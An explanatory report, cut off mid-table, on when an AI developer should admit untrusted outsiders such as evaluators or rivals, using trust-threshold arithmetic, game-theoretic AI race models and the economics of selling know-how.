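# Letting an untrusted outsider into a sensitive AI project, and what sharing information with rivals risks

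## When is it worth letting in an outsider you do not trust?

Groups that build powerful technology usually keep their work secret, but few can do everything alone. They may need someone else's money or machines, a safety check that the public will believe, or an agreement with a competitor who is close behind. Getting any of these tends to mean giving some access to people whose aims are uncertain, and nobody can take back what those people learn.

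The competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have wanted outside scrutiny while being wary of the people who would provide it. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six employees of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets.

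"The project" here means the group that holds the sensitive work and decides who gets access to it. An "outsider" is any party outside that group whose goals or reliability the project cannot be sure of.

### The outsiders and what they might learn

The most worrying outsider is usually a rival trying to build the same technology, but rivals can still have a good deal to offer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviews why hostile states have worked together on strategic technology. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Some ventures, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one state can pay. Regular contact can also make an accidental clash less likely. A rival can also offer to hold back in a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage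 and Hadfield, 2019) cites OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

An evaluator such as METR may find faults that the project has missed, and its good opinion carries more weight than the project's own. But a source told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can be the same information the company regards as crucial intellectual property, so the evaluator who could help most could often do a lot of damage too. A government can lend legitimacy and may know of threats that a private firm cannot see, but it may also want the technology for its own purposes. Investors and suppliers bring money, chips and data centres, or access to a market. Bucknall and colleagues recall that American firms set up joint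 ventures in China to reach customers and talent, and that these ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry.

What the outsider learns matters as much as who it is. A project can reveal its capability level (how far along it is) without explaining how it got there. It can also share safety methods and warnings of threats, such as an attempted theft or dangerous behaviour found in testing. Or it can share know-how, meaning the methods, code, data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that would help a recipient advance.

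These categories overlap. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without compromising anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods are not always so easy to separate from know-how. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it and makes models both safer and better at their tasks. Even a testing technique can count as know-how. Evaluators may tell a model to think step by step to see how well it can perform, and that instruction turned out to improve performance on many tasks for anyone who used it.

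### Why the project cannot simply ask

A project cannot learn whether an outsider means well by asking, because a hostile party would give the same answer as a friendly one. Economists call this a problem of private information, meaning something one party knows about itself that the other cannot observe. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes the standard account, in which a self-interested party will reveal facts selectively, distort them or make them up if it can do so without a later penalty. Not everybody behaves like this, but it is hard to find out who does.

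Private information leads to adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the parties one would least like to accept it. Suppose ten parties might want access to a project, of which six would use it as agreed and four are hostile. If the project picked one at random, it would have a 0.6 chance of getting an honest partner. Now suppose it invites applications and charges a fee. All four hostile parties apply, because stolen know-how is worth a lot to them, but only three of the six honest ones do. The chance that an applicant is honest falls to three in seven, or 0.43.

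A deal can also fail even when both sides know everything about each other. An outsider may sincerely intend to keep a secret and find two years later that it would gain more by using it. This is a commitment problem, in which one side would gain by breaking the deal later and cannot bind itself now. The sociologist James Coleman defined trust in similar terms. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) summarises his definition as handing over resources with no enforceable commitment from the recipient, as when somebody lends a car. Contracts help, but Furlong notes that no contract can cover everything that might happen and that policing one can cost more than the deal is worth.

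A public promise binds even less, because the party that made it can usually revise it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI safety levels by the time its models reached the third. When it released a model under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests in the original commitment. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Either way, the company could change the commitment without anyone else's consent.

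### The trust threshold

Coleman's *Foundations of social theory* (1990) also gives a rule for deciding when to take the risk, and James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) sets it out in symbols. Coleman explained the thinking behind the rule in an earlier lecture, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981–82), which compares deciding whether to trust someone with deciding whether to place a bet. His main example comes from the London merchant bank Hambros. One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the bank. He needed £200,000 in cash within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without it. The manager arranged the money in minutes, with no contract or paperwork. He knew exactly what the bank might lose and had a rough idea of the future business it might gain. The main unknown was whether the shipowner would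 repay.

For a project, let G be the gain if the outsider cooperates, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability that it cooperates. If refusing is worth nothing either way, then letting the outsider in is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L

and a project with no particular taste for or fear of risk should go ahead when this is positive, that is, when pG > (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so

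p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation at which letting the outsider in is worthwhile. Someone who stands to win $10 or lose $5 needs only a one-in-three chance of winning. If the Hambros manager had expected an eventual profit of £20,000 (an invented figure), he would have needed to be about 91% sure that the shipowner would cooperate.

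A project can usually offer an outsider something between full access and none. With full access, the outsider works directly with the code and weights. With limited access, it runs tests through a controlled connection and reads summaries of internal results.

| Access | G | L | Trust threshold | Average worth at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 100 | 0.71 | −16 |
| Limited | 25 | 20 | 0.44 | +7 |

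At p = 0.6, full access yields 24 in expected gain against 40 in expected loss. Limited access yields 15 against 8. A project that considered only full access would turn the outsider away and forgo the 7 units, so it has to ask how much to share as well as whether to share. (The applicants who paid the fee, at 0.43, fall just short even of the lower threshold.)

Limited access can remain the best choice as trust increases. Full access is better than no access once p exceeds 0.71, but at p = 0.75 it is worth 5, while limited access is worth nearly 14. Moving from limited to full access adds 15 to the gain and 80 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 80/95, or 0.84. Between 0.44 and 0.84, the project does best by giving the outsider limited access.

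Limiting access lowers the threshold only because it cuts L by a larger proportion than G. In the example, it cuts L by four fifths and G by three eighths. If it cut both in equal proportion, the threshold would stay at 0.71 and the halfway offer would be pointless. The same reasoning applies to the trust game, a standard experiment in which one player hands any part of a sum of money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) proves that, under some simple assumptions about how the second player responds, the first player should hand over everything or nothing, because handing over less shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss together.

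So the task is to find the parts of the work that carry much of the benefit and little of the danger. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to attempt this. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information stay off limits, and NDTV describes three tiers of access, with the lowest allowing only narrow investigations. Technical methods that let an outsider check a claim without seeing the secret behind it could reduce L further.

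### Where the rule needs care

Coleman's rule assumes that refusing has a value of zero, which is seldom right. A government that a project turns away may legislate, and an investor may fund a rival instead. James objects that Coleman's model ends when one party declines to trust, whereas in practice that party can monitor the other, take out insurance or go to court. In James's own model, an employer can supervise a worker at a cost, and supervised workers are more likely to do what they agreed.

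Askell and colleagues deal with the point about refusal by giving all four outcomes a value. Let *a* be what the project gets if both sides cooperate, *b* if only the project does, *c* if the project holds back from an outsider who would have cooperated, and *d* if neither cooperates. Cooperation then pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

This is the same rule with G = a − c and L = d − b. Both G and L compare an outcome with what would happen without the outsider, and in a race *c* and *d* depend heavily on what rivals do next.

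Suppose that refusing loses the project 10 units whatever the outsider is like. For full access, G rises to 50 and L falls to 90, so the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.64. For limited access, the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.22. At p = 0.6, full access is still a mistake, since its expected loss is 16 units and refusing loses only 10. The loss from refusing is therefore a much better argument for limited access than for full access. The outsider also has a reason to exaggerate this loss.

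The comparison should also include waiting, because a project that refuses an outsider now can still admit them later, whereas it cannot undo a disclosure. If six months of waiting would show for certain whether the outsider is reliable, the project could then give full access in the 60% of cases where they are and refuse in the rest. That would yield an average of 24 units, compared with 7 from limited access today, so waiting would be better unless the delay destroyed more than about 70% of the gain.

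A project learns less than that from a real delay, and in a race the delay does more harm. As rivals catch up, the outsider's money or restraint comes too late to matter much, and the secrets lose value because others have found them independently. Both effects reduce the benefit of waiting. The shipowner's half-hour deadline had a similar effect on Hambros, leaving it no time to learn anything new about him. A project can sometimes get around the problem by granting limited access first and watching how the outsider behaves, though a patient enemy would behave well at that stage and wait for more access.

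A well-meaning outsider can still be careless and lose a laptop. Askell and colleagues point out that an AI company may fail to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety, and so break an agreement without intending to. Coleman's banker had to believe in the shipowner's ability to repay as well as his honesty, and the *p* in the rule likewise has to cover both ability and motives. If a project is 90% sure of an evaluator's motives, and thinks a well-meaning evaluator has a 75% chance of keeping the material secure, then *p* is about 0.68, below the 0.84 at which full access beats limited access. Complete certainty about motives would raise *p* only to 0.75, so such an evaluator needs better security more than further evidence of good motives.

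All of this assumes that the project knows p. Coleman thought p was often the least well known of the three quantities, and he saw the search for information mainly as a way to move the estimate well above or below the threshold. James complains that the model has no account of where p comes from. A bad guess matters less with limited access, where an error of 0.1 in p changes the worth of access by 4.5 units, compared with 14 for full access.

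An outsider who wants to be let in can also manipulate the guess. Gabbay and Leenders, in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, studied recruitment into network marketing, where participants sell through friends and relatives. The recruiters told stories that presented the cost of involving one's family as a benefit. An outsider could use a good story to skew a project's estimates of G and L in the same way, which is one reason to prefer evidence that a hostile party would find hard to fake.

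The value of p depends on the task and the incentives as well as on the outsider. Furlong stresses that trust concerns a particular party doing a particular thing, and that strong enough incentives can make even an honest person unreliable. James cites experiments by Snijders and Keren in which people were less likely to honour trust the more they stood to gain by exploiting it. An outsider with full access has more to gain by exploiting it, so the project should probably use a lower p for full access. If p is 0.6 for limited access and 0.4 for full access, full access is worth −44 rather than −16.

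The hardest question about L is whose losses to include. When a car's brakes fail, the harm can fall on pedestrians who never bought the car, and a leaked AI model could likewise hurt people who had no part in the deal. Others might be harmed even if the outsider keeps its word, since joint safety work can advance dangerous capabilities across the field. They may also benefit if scrutiny catches a serious fault. Suppose a betrayal would harm the public as much as it harms the project. Counting both losses doubles L, which raises the threshold for full access to 0.83 and the threshold for limited access to 0.62. At p = 0.6, the expected value of limited access falls from +7 to −1, but a project that counted only its own losses would still go ahead. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm, because most of it falls on other people.

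## What does a rival do when it learns how far ahead you are?

A rival's next move in a race depends partly on what it knows about the project. If the project reveals only its capability level, for example by publishing a test score, the rival gets no know-how to copy but may still react. It may relax if it learns that it is hopelessly behind. If it learns that it is nearly level, it may skip safety work to get in front, and the project may then do the same.

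Researchers who have modeled such races mathematically reach different conclusions about whether openness makes a race safer, mostly because they make different assumptions about what each side can see and whether it can respond.

### When the best performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

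A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in ability tend to outweigh anything a team could gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

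Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They consider three settings: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, know nothing about capabilities and are both completely safe. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

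If each team knows its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/2. Weak teams take large risks because they will probably lose anyway, and the extra danger matters only if they win.

If everybody knows everything, the stronger team has to leave its rival no reason to overtake. When the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s, the rival can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s, or overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth more only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e. With e = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap.

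Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.7 and wins with a 30% risk of disaster. If both know both, the leader can keep a safety of only 0.2 and still stay ahead, so the risk rises to 80%. Now suppose the weaker team has a capability of 0.3. The risk with private information is still 30%, but with public information the leader knows it is 1.1 ahead and can stay completely safe. Openness therefore helps when the teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. Only a quarter of possible pairs are at least 1 apart, so on average openness raises the risk, from 33% to 42%.

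The table applies the formulas to this case and three others, all with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity nearly halves the risk. Raising µ to 10, so that capabilities vary widely, also makes the race much safer, but less so when capabilities are public. With private information, a serious risk arises only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary this much. Public information creates a serious risk whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

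The last row is an exception to the rule that more information means more danger. At an enmity of 0.5, a losing team still gets half the value of its rival's success, so the leader needs a gap of only 0.5 to stay completely safe. With private information, even the strongest possible team in that row reaches only two thirds of full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep quiet otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

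For a project deciding what to reveal, the useful comparison is between the last two columns of the table, where the effect of openness ranges from 9 points worse to 14 points better. The zeros are of little use because they require each team to be ignorant of its own abilities, which a project cannot arrange by keeping quiet.

The formulas also assume a fixed number of teams, but an impressive result may lead a new team to enter. In the first row, a third team would raise the risk with public information from 42% to 53%.

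### When luck plays a part

A team that is ahead by a hair in this model wins every time. Research is seldom so predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuild the model for two states with an element of chance. Performance is still capability minus safety, but a state with a performance lead of k now wins with probability

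1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness changes how much a state gains by cutting corners on safety. Suppose two states are exactly level and one lowers its safety by 0.2. If that state wins, the risk of disaster is 20 percentage points higher than it would have been. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% at m = 1, which is hardly worth the added risk, or from 50% to 88% at m = 10, which may well be worth it.

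Openness still leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart and to cut corners when they learn they are close. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Lowering m helps most in close races, which is where openness causes harm. When information is private, the danger comes largely from weak states taking risks, and they become more careful much more slowly as m falls. At very low values of m, no state takes any risks and the information makes no difference.

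The reversal may be smaller than it sounds. With infinite decisiveness and the same capability and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. In this example, openness adds little net risk even at the extreme where it should be most dangerous.

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an extension in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, so it chooses less safety. Suppose the two count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Each state then chooses at most 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted and there were no ceiling at complete safety. The danger also rises in the other two information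 settings. A project that is far ahead therefore still has reason to worry about a careless laggard, even one with no chance of catching up.

The practical advice is to be open about capability early, when progress is uncertain, and more guarded near the finish. But decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident the participants sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed a bomb was within reach. Confidence can also be mistaken, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous.

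They also use the Cold War to illustrate the two effects of openness. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower had not treated the American programme as urgent, but he then sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. This fits the prediction that a public demonstration makes a close rival hurry.

That same month the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. In their model, a leader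 that discovers such a large gap ought to relax, but the Americans still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and the missile race fits it only up to 1961.

In other models too, a wide gap does not always reduce the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology makes a pause easier to sustain. But for some parameter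 values, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A project that reveals a comfortable lead and then slows down could give its rival that chance.

### When each side can respond to the other

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side makes one choice about safety before the race. Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can't happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk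 rises or stays the same as the leader's capability gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Each firm can race or "pace", which means advancing at speed g so that capability never gets ahead of safety. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. If its rival races, a firm adds (1 − g)α to its own profit growth by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on how the danger compares with these two amounts. They measure the danger by the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

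With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Both prefer this to a world where they both keep to the safe speed, so they would soon break a promise to keep to it.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, which sets how much less the firms value later profits, firms that start level at the safety threshold each get 0.400 per unit of initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither wants to pace alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leading firm gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing.

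Above 1, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. So greater danger makes restraint easier, as long as both firms know about it. For a project that wants its rival to slow down, evidence of danger may be more useful than evidence of capability.

An important limit on these results is that the leader keeps racing if capability is already far ahead of safety when the firms begin to think about pacing. It would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

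### How a hidden lead undermines restraint

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A rival sees the model only at deployment, which is also when its profits and risks begin. In the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if it detects the other exceeding the safe speed. The lag weakens this threat because a firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. The rival can only match its speed from then on, so it never closes the gap.

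The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the earlier numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety threshold.

| Lag | Lead before the rival reacts | Worth of racing in secret | Worth of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 but no longer, measured in arbitrary units rather than months or years. If the hazard were 0.6, the longest tolerable lag would be about 0.09. When the hazard is below 0.5, no lag is short enough, and when it is 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag.

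Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and they suggest that an evaluator working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the lag before rivals learn of it. This would be a reason to admit an evaluator even if it never found a fault, provided it could tell rivals how far the company had got. Openness makes restraint possible, but racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so firms will hold back only if they expect each other to.

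Faster news can even do harm when trust is low. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. When both firms are known to be rational and news is immediate, they stop at or before a definite point. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops falls behind for a long time before its rival notices and follows. In one numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

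Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might face a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. In an example with an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, the outcome depends on the average delay before news arrives. If the delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still agree to stop together at the start, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, racing is the only equilibrium. News then arrives soon enough for a firm to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither ever gets it. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

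Even an 8% chance can be enough to base such a decision on here, because if both firms stop, each gets about 8.5 times what it would get from racing forever. In terms of the trust threshold, G is large and L is small. Surprisingly, better monitoring can raise the threshold, because it gives each firm a safer alternative to trusting the other.

### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance sets each team's capability, and openness means the teams learn the gap between them once, before each makes a single choice about safety. Neither team can see the other's choice in time to respond to it. A team that knows the gap can therefore work out how much safety it needs to sacrifice, but it cannot reward a rival for being careful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, each firm keeps watching how fast the other is moving and can punish it for speeding up.

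A project can publish a single score, which shows where it stands, or regular reports, which also show how fast it is moving. A rival can make its own restraint depend on regular reports. The first report is risky because it arrives before either side has any reason to trust the arrangement. If the race is decisive and the report shows that the two are nearly level, it could set off a sprint. A project that wants mutual restraint would probably do better to agree on later reports, and on what happens after a breach, before exchanging the first one.

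Commercial AI seems closer to the continuing competition Fudenberg and Koh describe than to a race with one winner. Companies sell rival models side by side, change their plans often and keep unreleased models in house. The race would be a better comparison if one developer could gain an advantage that others could never overcome, but it is uncertain whether that can happen.

Some of their other assumptions are less realistic. One is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how quickly the danger grows above it. In practice, developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and one that thinks the hazard is 0.4 will race while one that thinks it is 0.9 would rather pace. The lag model also treats an AI system as harmless until its developer deploys it, but a system could cause harm while its developer was still using it internally. That possibility would make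 a secret sprint less attractive to a firm that understood the risk, but a sprint would expose outsiders to a danger they could not see.

These models all assume that what a rival learns is true, but a false claim can also produce a race, as Khrushchev's boast shows. The models also fix in advance who knows what, although developers usually decide what to publish. If developers with large leads tend to announce them, a rival may take silence as a sign that the race is close, so a project that says nothing could provoke the sprint it was trying to avoid.

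In a short summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of the technology, which makes it unwise to cut corners on safety. This is plausible, but a company might also pay for safety research because customers want reliable products or because it fears regulation. If uncertainty keeps laboratories careful, publishing results will become more dangerous as the route to more powerful systems becomes clearer, but it may not if customers and regulators are the reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own, and ask readers to check a model's assumptions against real races.

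## What does a project lose when it shares how its work is done?

Know-how gives a rival something to copy, which a test score does not. Outsiders also often want it in return for money or cooperation, so a project considering sharing it is in much the same position as someone selling a secret.

### Why a secret is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the market for information. A buyer does not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have obtained it without paying.

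Suppose an idea would be worth 100 to a buyer if it works, and the buyer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it does. Without seeing the idea, the buyer will offer at most 20. The seller knows the idea works but would lose 50 by sharing it, perhaps because the buyer would become a stronger competitor. The seller therefore refuses the offer, even though any price between 50 and 100 would leave both better off. If the seller explains the idea to prove that it works, the buyer's estimate rises to 1, but the buyer no longer needs to pay because it already has the idea.

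If the buyer offered 20, only people with worthless ideas would accept. Raising the offer to 50 would also attract people with good ideas, but the buyer would be paying 50 for ideas worth 20 on average. The seller therefore has to raise the buyer's estimate of the probability that the idea is good to at least 0.5, without giving away its substance. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead judge by what similar information had been worth to them in the past, which would underpay anyone with an unusually good secret.

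Arrow thought the law could offer only partial protection, because it is very hard to say where one item of information ends and another begins. Using information in a product also reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, add that a court may be unable to tell whether a buyer learned something from the seller or could have worked it out alone. Even a contract that specifies exactly what is being sold may reveal the idea.

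Arrow saw these leaks as partly good for society as a whole. Information costs little to copy, so once it exists, letting everyone use it is most efficient, although inventors then have less reason to produce more. That argument depends on the information doing good wherever it goes, which is doubtful for a method that would help a careless developer build a dangerous model.

### Revealing first and still getting paid

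Anton and Yao (1994) found in *Expropriation and Inventions* that an inventor with little money and no legal protection can sometimes reveal an invention first and negotiate afterwards. Once one firm knows the invention, the inventor can threaten to tell a competitor, which Anton and Yao later called a "blackmail" threat. The firm then pays the inventor to keep quiet.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 to a firm that has it alone, but only 30 to each firm if two have it. A competitor would pay at most 30 to learn it, so the first firm can promise the inventor 31 on condition that nobody else gets the invention. The inventor cannot do better by going to the competitor, and the firm keeps 69. But if two informed firms would compete away all their profits, the competitor would pay nothing, and the inventor would gain nothing by carrying out a threat to sell to it.

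An independent inventor has little to lose by revealing the idea. The seller in the earlier example loses 50, so a payment of 31 is not enough. An AI project is usually more like that seller, because it has to keep competing with whoever it tells. Its threat to tell a second rival is also less believable, since doing so would leave it with two stronger competitors. The threat is more useful to someone who doesn't plan to build the technology, such as a small research firm that only wants to sell a method.

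Anton and Yao's 2002 paper considers a seller who reveals only part of an idea. Two firms are trying to develop the same product, which is worth 100 to a firm that succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. Suppose each has a 0.2 chance of success, and the seller's full know-how would raise a firm's chance to 0.6. The firm that buys it then succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × 0.8, worth 48. The other firm succeeds alone with probability 0.2 × 0.4, worth 8. If the firms knew what the seller had, each would bid up to the difference, 40.

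But the firms don't know that the know-how exists, so the seller proves it by publicly demonstrating enough to raise both firms' chances to 0.4. Buying the rest is now worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100, or 36, and losing the auction is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 100, or 16. The highest bid falls to 20, so the seller has given away half the value of the know-how.

A seller with nothing left to reveal could give the same demonstration as one with more to offer, so the seller also has to put up a bond, which is money it loses if the buyer makes no profit. A seller with valuable know-how in reserve is more likely to make the buyer succeed, so it can accept terms that would be too risky for a pretender. In Anton and Yao's model, a seller with a smaller bond has to reveal more and earns less. With no bond, buyers cannot tell good sellers from pretenders by a partial demonstration.

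A well-funded project can prove more about its method while revealing less of it, even without technical ways to check hidden claims. For instance, it can accept payment only if the method improves the outsider's results. A project may still prefer to keep its biggest advances out of any deal. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models firms whose disclosures help imitators and also let them infer how large the advance is. In the model, when legal protection is weak, firms protect their large inventions mainly through secrecy.

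### How long the secret would have lasted

A secret that rivals would discover next month is worth much less than one they would not find for years. Suppose a project gains 10 units a month from being the only one with a method. If it gives the method away ten months before anyone else would have found it, it loses 100 units, the loss from full access in the earlier trust threshold example. If rivals were only four months from finding it, the project loses 40. With the gain from cooperation still at 40, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

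Outsiders cannot observe how long an AI company's secrets last, but they can measure how long followers take to match the leaders' performance. Most estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into a single capability score. By this score, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method favours open-weight models, because they only have to come out ahead in 5% of repeated estimates that allow for uncertainty in the scores. If they must have the higher score outright, the gap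 is six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Testers gave models 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has fewer of them, and warns against applying any of these results to other abilities.

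Other estimates use different models or comparisons. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3, a successor to the model AISI tested. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match the leaders' earlier scores. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones since 2023.

| Source | Followers | Abilities | Gap behind the leaders |
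|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
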